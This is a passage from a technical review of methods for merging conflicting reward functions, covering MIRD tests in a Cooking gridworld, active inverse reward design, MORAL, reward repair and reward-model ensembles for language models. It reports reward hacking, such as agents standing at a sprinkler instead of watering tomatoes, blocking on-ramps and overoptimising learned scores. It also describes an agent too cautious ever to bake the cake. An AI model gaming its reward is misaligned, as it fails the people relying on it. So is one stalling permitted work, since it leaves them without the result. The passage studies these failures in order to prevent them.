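The first Cooking test used the inputs from that example, with cake, toast and pasta weights of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the same behaviour twice, because criterion 1 requires keeping the flour while the strong version of criterion 3 requires making dough.

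| Method | What the agent did | Criterion 1 | Criterion 3, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, uniform points, convex combinations of the feature-by-feature set, MIRD-IF | Kept the flour | Pass | Fail |
| MIRD, convex combinations of the inputs | Made dough | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted sum | Made dough, then cake or toast | Fail | Pass |

Every pass under one criterion is a fail under the other, so this test can't show that any method is better. It shows which methods leave pasta as a possibility. The weighted sum's pass also overstates how well it does. Making dough is supposed to keep both cake and toast available, but an agent with a single reward has no reason to keep both available, so it goes on to make one of them.

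The test is also insensitive to how much a method allows for the possibility that Alice wants pasta. In a simplified kitchen with one jar of flour and no walking, an agent that uses uniform points has average weights of 1.5 for cake, 1.5 for toast and 1 for pasta. Making dough now instead of one step later raises the discounted value from 1.44 to 1.47, a gain of 0.03. But there is a one-in-four chance that Alice wants only pasta, in which case making dough would lose 0.98. The expected loss is about 0.25, so the agent keeps the flour for any $\lambda$ above 0.12.

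At $\lambda = 1$, a probability of only about 3% that Alice wants nothing but pasta would be enough for a method to keep the flour. The methods that kept it could therefore differ widely in the probability they assign to Alice wanting pasta. In the Gaussian distribution, for example, pasta has the highest weight of the three foods in about 16% of draws, and the result is the same as with uniform points. The differences between the methods would have been clearer with a lower $\lambda$.

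### Too cautious to bake

In the second test, the two input rewards agreed. The hand-written reward gave cake a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The other, which RLSP inferred from a kitchen that already contained a cake, gave cake a weight of about 0.1 and the other features weights near zero. The cake weight is probably low because the uniform prior over earlier states allows pasts in which the cake was there from the start and nobody had to bake it. Shah and colleagues saw the same effect with the apples.

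Every reward function in the feature-by-feature set favours cake here, so the agent should bake a cake without considering toast or pasta. It baked one with every method except the Gaussian. With noise of variance 1 on each input, the Gaussian method's merged weight on cake has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so there is a 22% chance that its true value is negative.

That may not sound like enough to stop an agent whose average reward favours cake, but the planner compares the risk with the cost of a short delay. Baking now instead of one step later gains only 2% of 0.55, or 0.011. The expected harm, averaged over all draws, is

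$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-\theta_{\text{cake}},\,0)\big] \approx 0.088$$

which is eight times as large. The same comparison applies at the next step and every step after that, so the agent never bakes.

The Gaussian method's noise has a fixed size, so someone could pass this test by choosing a smaller variance, but the right variance would be different for every pair of inputs.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues present this as a test of both the medium and weak versions of criterion 3, but it can't distinguish between them. The two versions differ only when the inputs agree and a mixed member of the set disagrees with them, as in the cheese and jam example. The medium column of the table is therefore supported only by theory. This was also the only test with an inferred reward, and that reward agreed with the hand-written one. **None of the tests required a method to resolve a conflict between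 an inferred reward and a designed one**, which is the problem Alice's assistant has.

### A strong wish for toast and a weak one for cake

The last test measured balance between two input reward functions. One gave toast a weight of 1 and the other foods 0, and the second rewarded only cake, with a weight of $x$. The agent should make dough, which both foods need, and then stop. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied $x$ from 0.01 to 0.7 and $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 5, and recorded the most common outcome over the five seeds for each combination.

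With the weighted sum, the agent made toast every time. Of the other six methods, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to lead the agent to make toast. An agent with a cake weight of 0.01 bakes a cake just as an agent with a weight of 0.7 does, if $k$ is large enough for the preference to show. MIRD fits its rewards to that behaviour, so the fitted weight on cake is about the same in both cases. The reward-space methods that build on the input weights carry $x$ into the merged distribution, so the penalty for losing the chance of cake shrinks as $x$ does. The Gaussian method was about equally robust for every $x$ because its spread doesn't depend on the inputs.

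MIRD had a different problem. The agent sometimes did nothing, because the fit can give dough a negative weight when every simulated trajectory shows toast. With ten trajectories per sample, about 18% of samples contain only toast. Doing nothing is a milder failure than making toast, because the agent can still make either food later.

MIRD-IF was less balanced than MIRD because the feature-by-feature set favours the input with the larger weight. Two of the set's members lead to toast and only one leads to cake. For the same reason, convex combinations of the whole set were less robust than convex combinations of the inputs. The table gives both MIRD-IF and uniform points a "yes" for balance, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Uniform points gives toast half the probability and cake a quarter for every $x$ in the test, so "roughly" would have been a fairer mark.

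### A coin flip between the inputs

The comparison leaves out an even simpler method: put half the probability on each input reward and none on anything else.

$$p(\theta = \tilde\theta^1) = p(\theta = \tilde\theta^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The analysis of this baseline is new, and nobody appears to have tested it in the Cooking environment. **On paper, the coin flip earns the same marks as MIRD on all four criteria.**

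- It fails criterion 1 because it leaves out the mixed members of the feature-by-feature set.
- It fails criterion 2 because it contains no trade-offs between those of the inputs.
- It meets the strong version of criterion 3, and so the other two. Every reward in the distribution is one of the inputs, so if the inputs lead to the same total of some feature, every reward in the distribution does too.
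- It meets criterion 4 because each input's behaviour has a probability of exactly one half. With MIRD and ten trajectories per sample, each has a probability of only about 18%.

A coin flip between the input rewards also has the worst-case bound of Theorem 2, since an agent that follows one of the inputs can't do worse than it would by following the worse one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain their bound by comparing it to a random choice between the inputs, but they don't include that choice among the baselines. For the coin flip, the bound requires no proof about feature matching and holds in any environment, with exact or soft planning, even when the true reward isn't linear in the features. In the example of two children fighting over a single cake, the coin flip leads to no cakes or two, while MIRD can lead to one.

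MIRD's best remaining argument is scale. Suppose the agent has one piece of dough and doesn't need to walk, and uses the coin flip with weights of $x$ for cake and 1 for toast. Making toast now is worth 0.5 under the average reward, and waiting a step is worth 0.49. Making toast also destroys the chance of cake, an expected loss of $0.49x$. The agent therefore waits only if

$$\lambda x > \frac{0.01}{0.49} \approx 0.02$$

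The same calculation for the reward-space methods gives the penalty weight that each of them needs when $x = 0.1$:

| Method | The agent keeps the dough if $\lambda$ is above about |
|---|---|
| Coin flip, inputs on a common scale | 0.02 |
| Coin flip | 0.20 |
| Uniform points | 0.41 |
| Convex combinations of the inputs | 0.80 |
| Convex combinations of the feature-by-feature set | 5.7 |
| Weighted sum | No value is high enough |

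The two convex combination rows match the order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed. The coin flip does better than either convex combination because it puts half of its probability on a reward function that gives reward only for cake. But the coin flip still depends on $x$, whereas MIRD mostly doesn't.

Range normalisation, in the first row of the table, removes that dependence with little computation. It divides each input by the gap between the best and worst totals that input can give in this kitchen, and then flips the coin. Cake and toast then have the same weight whatever $x$ was. This requires solving a few planning problems for each input, while MIRD needs a full run of IRL for every sample. Range normalisation also leaves the weight on dough at zero, so the agent has no reason to refuse to make any. Its results depend on which options are available, as in the $100 flight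 example, but so do the weights that MIRD fits.

MIRD may have another advantage when the agent has to act on the average of the distribution. In the earlier example, averaging the coin flip's rewards leads the agent to the mixed plate with nuts, while averaging MIRD's rewards can still favour the nut-free options. An option-value planner with $\lambda = 1$ would wait in that example even with the coin flip, so the difference matters mainly when waiting loses reward or nobody will reveal more about the reward function.

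The other advantage is that MIRD includes rewards for behaviour between the two extremes. If Alice wants toast on some evenings and cake on others, an agent with only two candidate rewards can't learn this from any later evidence. How much this helps depends on whether the fitted rewards make sense, and they didn't for the traveller choosing between cheap and fast flights.

MIRD's good result in the balance test is therefore evidence for taking the scale of a reward from behaviour, but not yet for mixing trajectories and fitting a new reward to the mixture, because no baseline was tested with its inputs on a common scale. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for most purposes and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution contains the true reward. They say that uniform points, which chooses each disputed weight at random from one of the two inputs, also works well if the only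 aim is to preserve option value.

### Later work

Searches by title and by method name found no replication of the Cooking results and no direct test of MIRD in another environment, but they didn't cover every paper that cites the MIRD paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites it as a study of ways to combine conflicting rewards, and relates the problem to disagreement between the people who label training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues named active reward learning, which none of their experiments covered, as the first thing to test next.

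In the closest later comparison, Baur and colleagues found that a shared posterior did better than averaging separately trained rewards. They attribute this partly to differences in scale, which fits the balance test. They also mention differences in shaping, meaning extra reward for progress that changes the numbers but not the best policy. Fitting rewards to behaviour should help with shaping too, because two rewards that differ only in this way lead an exact optimiser to the same behaviour. But their shared posterior comes from joint inference on the original feedback, which isn't possible with only two finished reward functions.

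RLSP, one of the sources that MIRD was meant to merge, has moved beyond grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots with continuous movement, where it is impossible to list every possible past. The new version trains one network to predict which action led to a state and another to predict the state before it, then runs the simulation backwards from the observed state. In some cases, the agent could imitate a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah performing it.

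The reward in that method is still linear, but in features that a neural network has learned. Lindner and colleagues kept it linear because a single state contains too little information to train a free-form reward, which might just reward being in that exact state. MIRD's theorems also require linear rewards, so one could at least state the feature-matching guarantee for robots like these. Testing it would be slow, since even one policy takes a long time to train in such an environment.

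## Settling the conflict with more human feedback

Merging determines how much probability remains on toast and on cake, but only Alice can say which she wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also consider how well a merged distribution would work as a prior for active reward learning. They suspect that the agent's questions will have to be relevant and timely as well as informative.

Human feedback can easily overcome a low prior probability. If every answer favours the true reward by 3 to 1 over the alternatives, it becomes the most probable candidate after about seven answers, even from a prior of 0.001. But no answer can raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose prior leaves out the true reward may become certain of something false.

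This can happen to the flight-booking assistant if it considers only its two input rewards, (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) on dollars and hours. Suppose Alice cares equally about a dollar and an hour, with weights of (−5, −5), so the five-hour flight for $2 suits her best. The assistant asks whether she prefers it to the $6 flight, then to the $1 flight, and she says yes both times. Her first answer is almost impossible under the first input, which scores the $6 flight 23 points higher. Her second answer is less unlikely under the second input, because that input scores the $1 flight only 5 points higher. With $k = 1$, the odds are now about 65 million to one in favor of the second input, so the assistant books the nine-hour flight for $1, even though Alice has just said she prefers the $2 flight.

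Including convex combinations of the inputs in the prior avoids this problem, because they represent the trade-offs in between. Alice's two answers together then indicate the range of trade-offs in which the $2 flight scores highest, so the same two questions are enough.

### Asking a designer to compare proxy rewards

Inverse reward design (IRD) learns only from the designer's final proxy reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah and colleagues split the design process into a series of questions. Each question offers a small set of proxy rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

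Their example is also about flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy until the agent books a nonstop flight for $7, which is the right choice, and doesn't notice that she has left out overnight flights. IRD can infer that the $7 flight was the best one available, but not how she would rank the others. Asking her to choose between two proxies that ignore stops can reveal this, if one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but when she picks the one that leads to the $8 flight, the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

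The model of the designer's answer is the IRD likelihood with only the proxies in the question as options, so a short sum replaces the integral that makes ordinary IRD so expensive. The agent chooses the set of proxies $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{Gain}(\mathcal{Q}) = H\big[\tilde\theta \mid \mathcal{Q}, \mathcal{D}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r^* \sim p(r^* \mid \mathcal{D})}\, H\big[\tilde\theta \mid \mathcal{Q}, r^*\big]$$

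Here $\tilde\theta$ is the proxy that the designer picks, $r^*$ is the true reward, $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of earlier questions and answers, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. Suppose the agent thinks Alice is equally likely to want toast or cake, and that 90% of the time she would pick the proxy that matches what she wants. The agent is completely unsure which proxy she will pick (1 bit), but would be fairly sure if it knew what she wanted (0.47 bits), so the gain is 0.53 bits. If she picked at random regardless of what she wanted, both terms would be 1 bit and the agent would learn nothing about the reward from her answer.

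Searching every possible set is too slow, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five proxies from a pool of 100. So Mindermann and colleagues built each set one proxy at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. They also designed "feature questions", in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the agent fixes the other weights at informative values.

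The researchers tested the method with a simulated designer in two domains, each with 20 features. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid, seeking hot objects and avoiding cold ones. The designer answered 20 questions about one training environment. After each answer, the agent planned in 100 new environments using the average reward function under its belief, and the researchers measured its regret.

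Questions using small random sets of proxies led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour in training, but asking about all the proxies again taught the agent little about the alternatives. Choosing the questions actively reduced regret further, and building sets one proxy at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

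The test most relevant to merging used a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while the proxy rewards in the questions stayed linear. The agent could still learn the true reward if its candidates included such interactions. **When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but had high regret in new environments.** This is the same failure as booking the nine-hour flight, and it happened even though the answers came from an unbiased designer.

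All these tests began with a uniform prior over a finite set of candidates, usually a million. A merged distribution could replace the uniform prior, but the experiments don't test this. The method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, such as lava, because every question is about behaviour in that environment.

### Different people, different rewards

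Active inverse reward design assumes that there is one true reward to find. But when the inputs come from different people, each input may accurately reflect what that person wants. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) address this in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) by learning a reward for each group of demonstrators and then asking someone how to balance them.

1. For each group, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward network $f_i$ and a policy that imitates the group. To make the scales comparable, the algorithm divides each reward by the size of the return its policy earns.
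2. The agent starts with a uniform belief over weight vectors $w$ that have no negative entries and a length of at most 1.
3. It trains on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f_i$, using the average weights under its current belief.
4. During training, it samples pairs of its own trajectories and keeps the pair that would make the best question.
5. A person says which of the two trajectories is better. The agent updates its belief about $w$ with the Bradley–Terry model and returns to step 3.

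A designer's own reward can be added to the list as one more $f_i$. The score for a question about trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ is

$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - p(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - p(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1 \mid w)\big]\Big)$$

where $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means that the person prefers $\tau_1$. Each term measures how much of the current belief one of the answers would remove. The two terms always add up to 1, so the score is highest, at one half, when the agent can't predict the answer. This happens when different weights strongly favour different trajectories, but also when the trajectories are so alike that the person would answer at random. The rule in active inverse reward design subtracts a second term to avoid questions of the latter kind.

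The demonstrations and questions concern behaviour, but MORAL combines the rewards by adding them, so **the merging itself happens in reward space**. Peschl and colleagues also describe its effect on behaviour. If the weights add up to 1 and training includes a bonus for randomness, the resulting policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution over trajectories that maximum entropy IRL assigns to group $i$.

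The divergence is large when the merged policy does something that a group would almost never do, so the best policy tends to be one that no group rules out. In the earlier choice between cake, toast and a mixed plate with nuts, with $k = 20$ and equal weights, the average divergence is about 4 for always serving the mixed plate and about 10 for always serving cake. MORAL would therefore favour the mixed plate, just as averaging the weights did. Reversing each divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \pi)$ would instead give the ordinary average of the groups' choice probabilities, which is the mixture that Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) uses.

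Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, using simulated answers to its questions. In one, Emergency, six people are lost in a burning room. A hand-written reward function gives the agent points for using a fire extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations show another agent saving people. The simulated answers favored saving everyone first and fighting the fire in the time left over. With 25 questions, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A standard method that learns one reward from preferences alone saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3, after 1,000 questions. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so the difference in the number of questions partly reflects the information MORAL started with.

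In Delivery, the agent gets a hand-written reward for delivering packages. One set of demonstrations shows an agent helping people, the other shows an agent cleaning up, and both agents avoid vases. With 25 questions per run, MORAL could reach many balances between delivering, helping and cleaning, and most runs came close to the requested ratio. The agent broke more vases when delivery had more weight, because the hand-written reward didn't penalize breaking them.

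MORAL needs a single expert to choose the final balance. It can represent a disagreement between two groups, but it provides no way to decide who should settle it or whether the other group should accept the result. It can also find only non-negative combinations of the rewards it started with, so if the right reward takes one weight from each group, the expert's answers can't produce it. Peschl and colleagues mention MIRD as closely related work and say they dropped its formal assumptions in favour of a practical method for neural networks.

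### Repairing a reward that is too optimistic

Sometimes the conflict is between a reward that someone designed and that person's reaction to the result. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designed reward and learn a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

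Any reward can take this form if $g$ is flexible enough, so the assumption about the conflict lies in how the method fits $g$. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, expects the designed reward to be mostly right but too generous to some kinds of bad behaviour. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}} + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

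The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is low when the repaired reward predicts the person's answers. The second term penalizes any correction to the pairs of trajectories in $\mathcal{D}^+$, which the designed reward already ranks as the person does. $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the pairs it ranks wrongly, and there the third term penalizes changes to the preferred trajectory's score, so lowering the other trajectory's score adds less to the loss.

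In one test, an agent should water tomatoes, but the designed reward also gives it points for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Suppose a trajectory at the sprinkler scores 10, one that waters three tomatoes scores 3, and the person prefers the watering. The fit could match this preference by raising the score for those three tomatoes or lowering the score for the sprinkler. Without the extra terms, it raised the tomatoes' score, and the agent kept returning to the same few and didn't explore the rest. With the extra terms, the sprinkler's score falls, and the agent follows the original reward for all the other tomatoes.

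Each question compares a trajectory from the current agent with one from a reference policy, such as an existing controller or a rough imitation of a few demonstrations. In each round, the algorithm trains an agent on the repaired reward, collects $n$ trajectories from it and $n$ from the reference policy, and requests feedback on all $n^2$ pairs. The reference policy doesn't need to be good, because it is there to contrast with the behaviour that exploits the reward. A randomly initialised policy gave largely similar results.

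Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four environments from earlier research on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high designed reward through unwanted behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the designed reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
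| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, reward repair outperformed every alternative in three of the four environments, and in traffic it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. Those two rounds used 722 comparisons in traffic and the tomato world, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. By the end of the experiments, reward repair had matched or beaten every alternative in all four environments. With nine runs per method, its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic.

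These numbers are small for preference learning, but collecting that many answers from experts would still have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them all. The comparisons also overlap heavily, since the 6,241 in one pandemic round involve only 158 trajectories. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so the repair had left some faults that an agent could exploit.

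### What the regret bound covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the algorithm that explores more widely. It keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. If comparing the current agent with the reference policy is nearly as informative as the most informative comparison within that set, it uses the usual pair. Otherwise it uses the most informative pair. When the environment's dynamics are known, the total regret after $T$ rounds is at most

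$$\tilde{O}\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{d} + BW\sqrt{d}\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

$C_1$ sets how much less informative the usual pair may be, $d$ is the number of features, and $W$ and $B$ limit the size of the weights and features. $\kappa$ is larger when some preferences are so strong that the answers barely depend on their exact strength, $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out logarithmic factors. The bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret per round. An earlier algorithm that learns from preferences alone has the same bound apart from constants, so the theorem doesn't show that starting from a designed reward saves any questions.

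The bound holds only if the true return is linear in known features of a trajectory and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also doesn't cover the main experiments, which always compared the current agent with the reference policy because the wider search was impractical there.

A second theorem covers that simpler version and shows that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The agent's trajectories are optimal under the repaired reward, so that reward ranks them at least as high as the reference policy's. If the repaired reward is consistent with every answer, and every answer is right, then the agent's trajectories are in fact at least as good. However, the theorem assumes noiseless answers based on how far each trajectory's actions fall short of optimal ones, while the experiments used noisy answers based on total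 reward.

A policy that is at least as good as the reference policy may still be much worse than the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which one correction leads the agent to an option that is better than the reference policy's but not the best available. The answer to every later question confirms that the agent's choice is better than the reference policy's, so the agent never tries the best option.

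### A bounded correction for robots

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, independently developed a similar method for robots. They also add a learned correction to an initial reward, which may come from a designer, a language model or IRL. They use the ordinary preference loss and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. They derive this design from a Gaussian prior centred on the initial reward. Shah and colleagues tried the same idea for combining a specified reward with one inferred from the state of a room.

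Adding a correction worked much better than retraining the initial reward. In a button-pressing task, a reward learned from demonstrations led to success only 20% of the time after fine-tuning on preferences, but 100% of the time when the researchers kept it fixed and added a correction. The robot learned even when they reversed the sign of the initial reward. However, because the correction is limited in size, it can't reverse the order of two situations that the initial reward scores more than 2 apart.

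When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this approach in their own environments, it performed poorly. In the tomato world, both trajectories in each question came from an agent heading for the sprinkler. The answers favoured trajectories that watered more tomatoes on the way, so the agent learned to value those tomatoes and never explored the others. The researchers suspect the approach works for robots because the initial rewards there already lead to useful progress. This seems likely, although they used a different training algorithm from the one in the robot study.

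### What happens when the answers are misread

| Method | Assumed source of the conflict | What the answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Active inverse reward design | The agent doesn't yet know the one true reward | The probability of each candidate reward |
| MORAL | People legitimately want different things | The balance between fixed rewards |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | The designed reward is mostly right but too optimistic | Any part of the designed reward |

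Alice's case fits the first row best, but her answers could mislead the assistant, as her earlier words may have. Suppose the assistant asks her ten times and, to impress her friends, she says each time that she wants toast. If its model treats each answer as favouring toast by 4 to 1, the odds after ten answers are about a million to one. But all ten answers may have the same cause, so the assistant should be much less sure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* warns that assuming too high a value of $\beta$, the designer's accuracy, can lead to overfitting, but lowering $\beta$ would only make the assistant's confidence grow more slowly with each repeated answer.

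MORAL limits the damage because the answers affect only how the rewards are weighted. Peschl and colleagues tested this in Delivery without the hand-written reward, using an expert who always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them. They say that this protection holds if every reward leads to safe behaviour on its own. The mixed plate with nuts shows that this isn't quite enough, since two rewards can each lead to safe food while their sum doesn't. Because answers affect only the weights, honest answers also can't correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

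When 10% of the answers were random, the behaviour of MORAL's agent moved sharply away from the requested balance. Higher error rates moved it further, but by less. Even with 30% random answers, the agent did slightly better with actively chosen questions than with randomly chosen questions that were all answered correctly.

The person's answers have much more influence in reward repair. If the designed reward ranks a pair correctly but the person's answer is wrong, the pair goes into $\mathcal{D}^-$. The loss then lowers the score of the better trajectory and protects that of the worse one. Other answers about similar trajectories can outweigh an isolated mistake, but not a consistent bias. In the tomato world, the method worked with slightly noisier answers but did worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise parameter. Doubling it would reduce a 90% chance of a correct answer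 to 75%.

The method was less sensitive to its assumption about the designed reward. It still outperformed the alternatives when that reward scored some good behaviour too low, although it needed more comparisons in the tomato world. When it started from a random reward in the tomato world, it didn't reach near-optimal performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

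A good initial reward can also compensate for bad answers. Cao and colleagues reversed some of the answers in the button-pressing task and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| Initial reward | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

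Their study is also the only one of these that used human answers. Five volunteers gave 400 answers about a simulated robot opening a window, and the robot learned faster with a hand-written initial reward than without one. The screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide, so their answers may have been more consistent than unaided judgments. They also had no reason to misreport what they wanted, whereas Alice might when her friends are listening.

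## Merging rewards or merging policies in language models

Developers of language models also learn several rewards from people's judgements, typically for helpfulness and harmlessness, and have to combine them. For each property, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The two scores conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. The developer can add the scores and train one language model on the total, or train a separate language model on each score and combine the language models.

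### Adding rewards and multiplying policies

A language model is a policy that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers usually start from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and use reinforcement learning (RL) to raise the expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{k}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

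The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)\big)$$

This is the soft-optimal policy for a one-step choice between whole responses, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of treating all responses alike. If the reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$, the exponential of the sum becomes a product:

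$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the best policy for $r_i$ alone. The formula is exact if every $\pi_i$ is optimal and all share the same reference model and penalty. When the weights add up to 1, the reference model cancels, leaving the geometric mean that averaging weights produced in the kitchen examples. Multiplying policies in this way is therefore the same as adding their rewards, so it belongs with the reward-space methods even though the developer combines only policies.

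### Scoring well on every property

A weighted sum lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example that compares two candidates with a reference response for each property that is just good enough. People would prefer the first candidate to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They would prefer the second 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a candidate's score relative to the reference is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the candidate. The totals are therefore 2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6, which both equal 4.4, although the second candidate will probably fail on helpfulness.

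Their remedy is to transform each score before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $\sigma$ term is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference on property $i$. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them. If people's judgements of the properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that they would prefer the response to the reference on every property. The product is 0.81 for the balanced candidate and 0.45 for the other, so with $k = 1$ training favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

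The transformation also shrinks the differences between high scores. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation. Training therefore pushes the model less toward extreme scores, where a learned reward model is least reliable.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used a larger reward model, not used in training, to check whether each response beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when they instead sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest total. The model had little opportunity to exploit the reward models in that setting, so the gain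 there probably came from requiring both properties. However, the test also required both properties, so it favoured the method designed to achieve that.

The developer still has to choose a trade-off, because a higher reference score makes a property count for more. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores in their RL tests. A later paper on combining objectives, *MAVIS* (2025), describes an alternative that maximises one objective while keeping the others above an adaptive threshold.

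None of this protects a property that no reward model measures. In the earlier choice between cake, toast and a mixed plate with nuts, the mixed plate still has the highest transformed sum if the reference score is 0.5 for each input.

### Several scores for one property

Developers can also train several reward models for the same property, hoping that their errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a penalty for variance among them. The aim was to prevent overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

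A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data in place of humans. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In half the tests, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree.

When the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the best-scoring one, taking the lowest score across the reward models or penalising variance between their scores prevented overoptimisation. Averaging the scores prevented it only with clean labels. All three methods improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With RL, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the objective also included a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20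 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that some kinds of reward hacking persisted in ensembles because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they still did not eliminate reward hacking. Later work surveyed in *UMM-RM* (2025) reduces the computing resources ensembles need by giving one network several outputs, or averages the parameters of several reward models into one.

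The members of a reward model ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so disagreement among them is a sign of error. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model estimate different quantities and can disagree when both are right, so taking the lower of their scores is a value judgment as well as a precaution against error.

### Averaging parameters

Training a new model for every weighting of the rewards is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead fine-tuned one network per reward from a shared starting point and averaged the networks' parameters:

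$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

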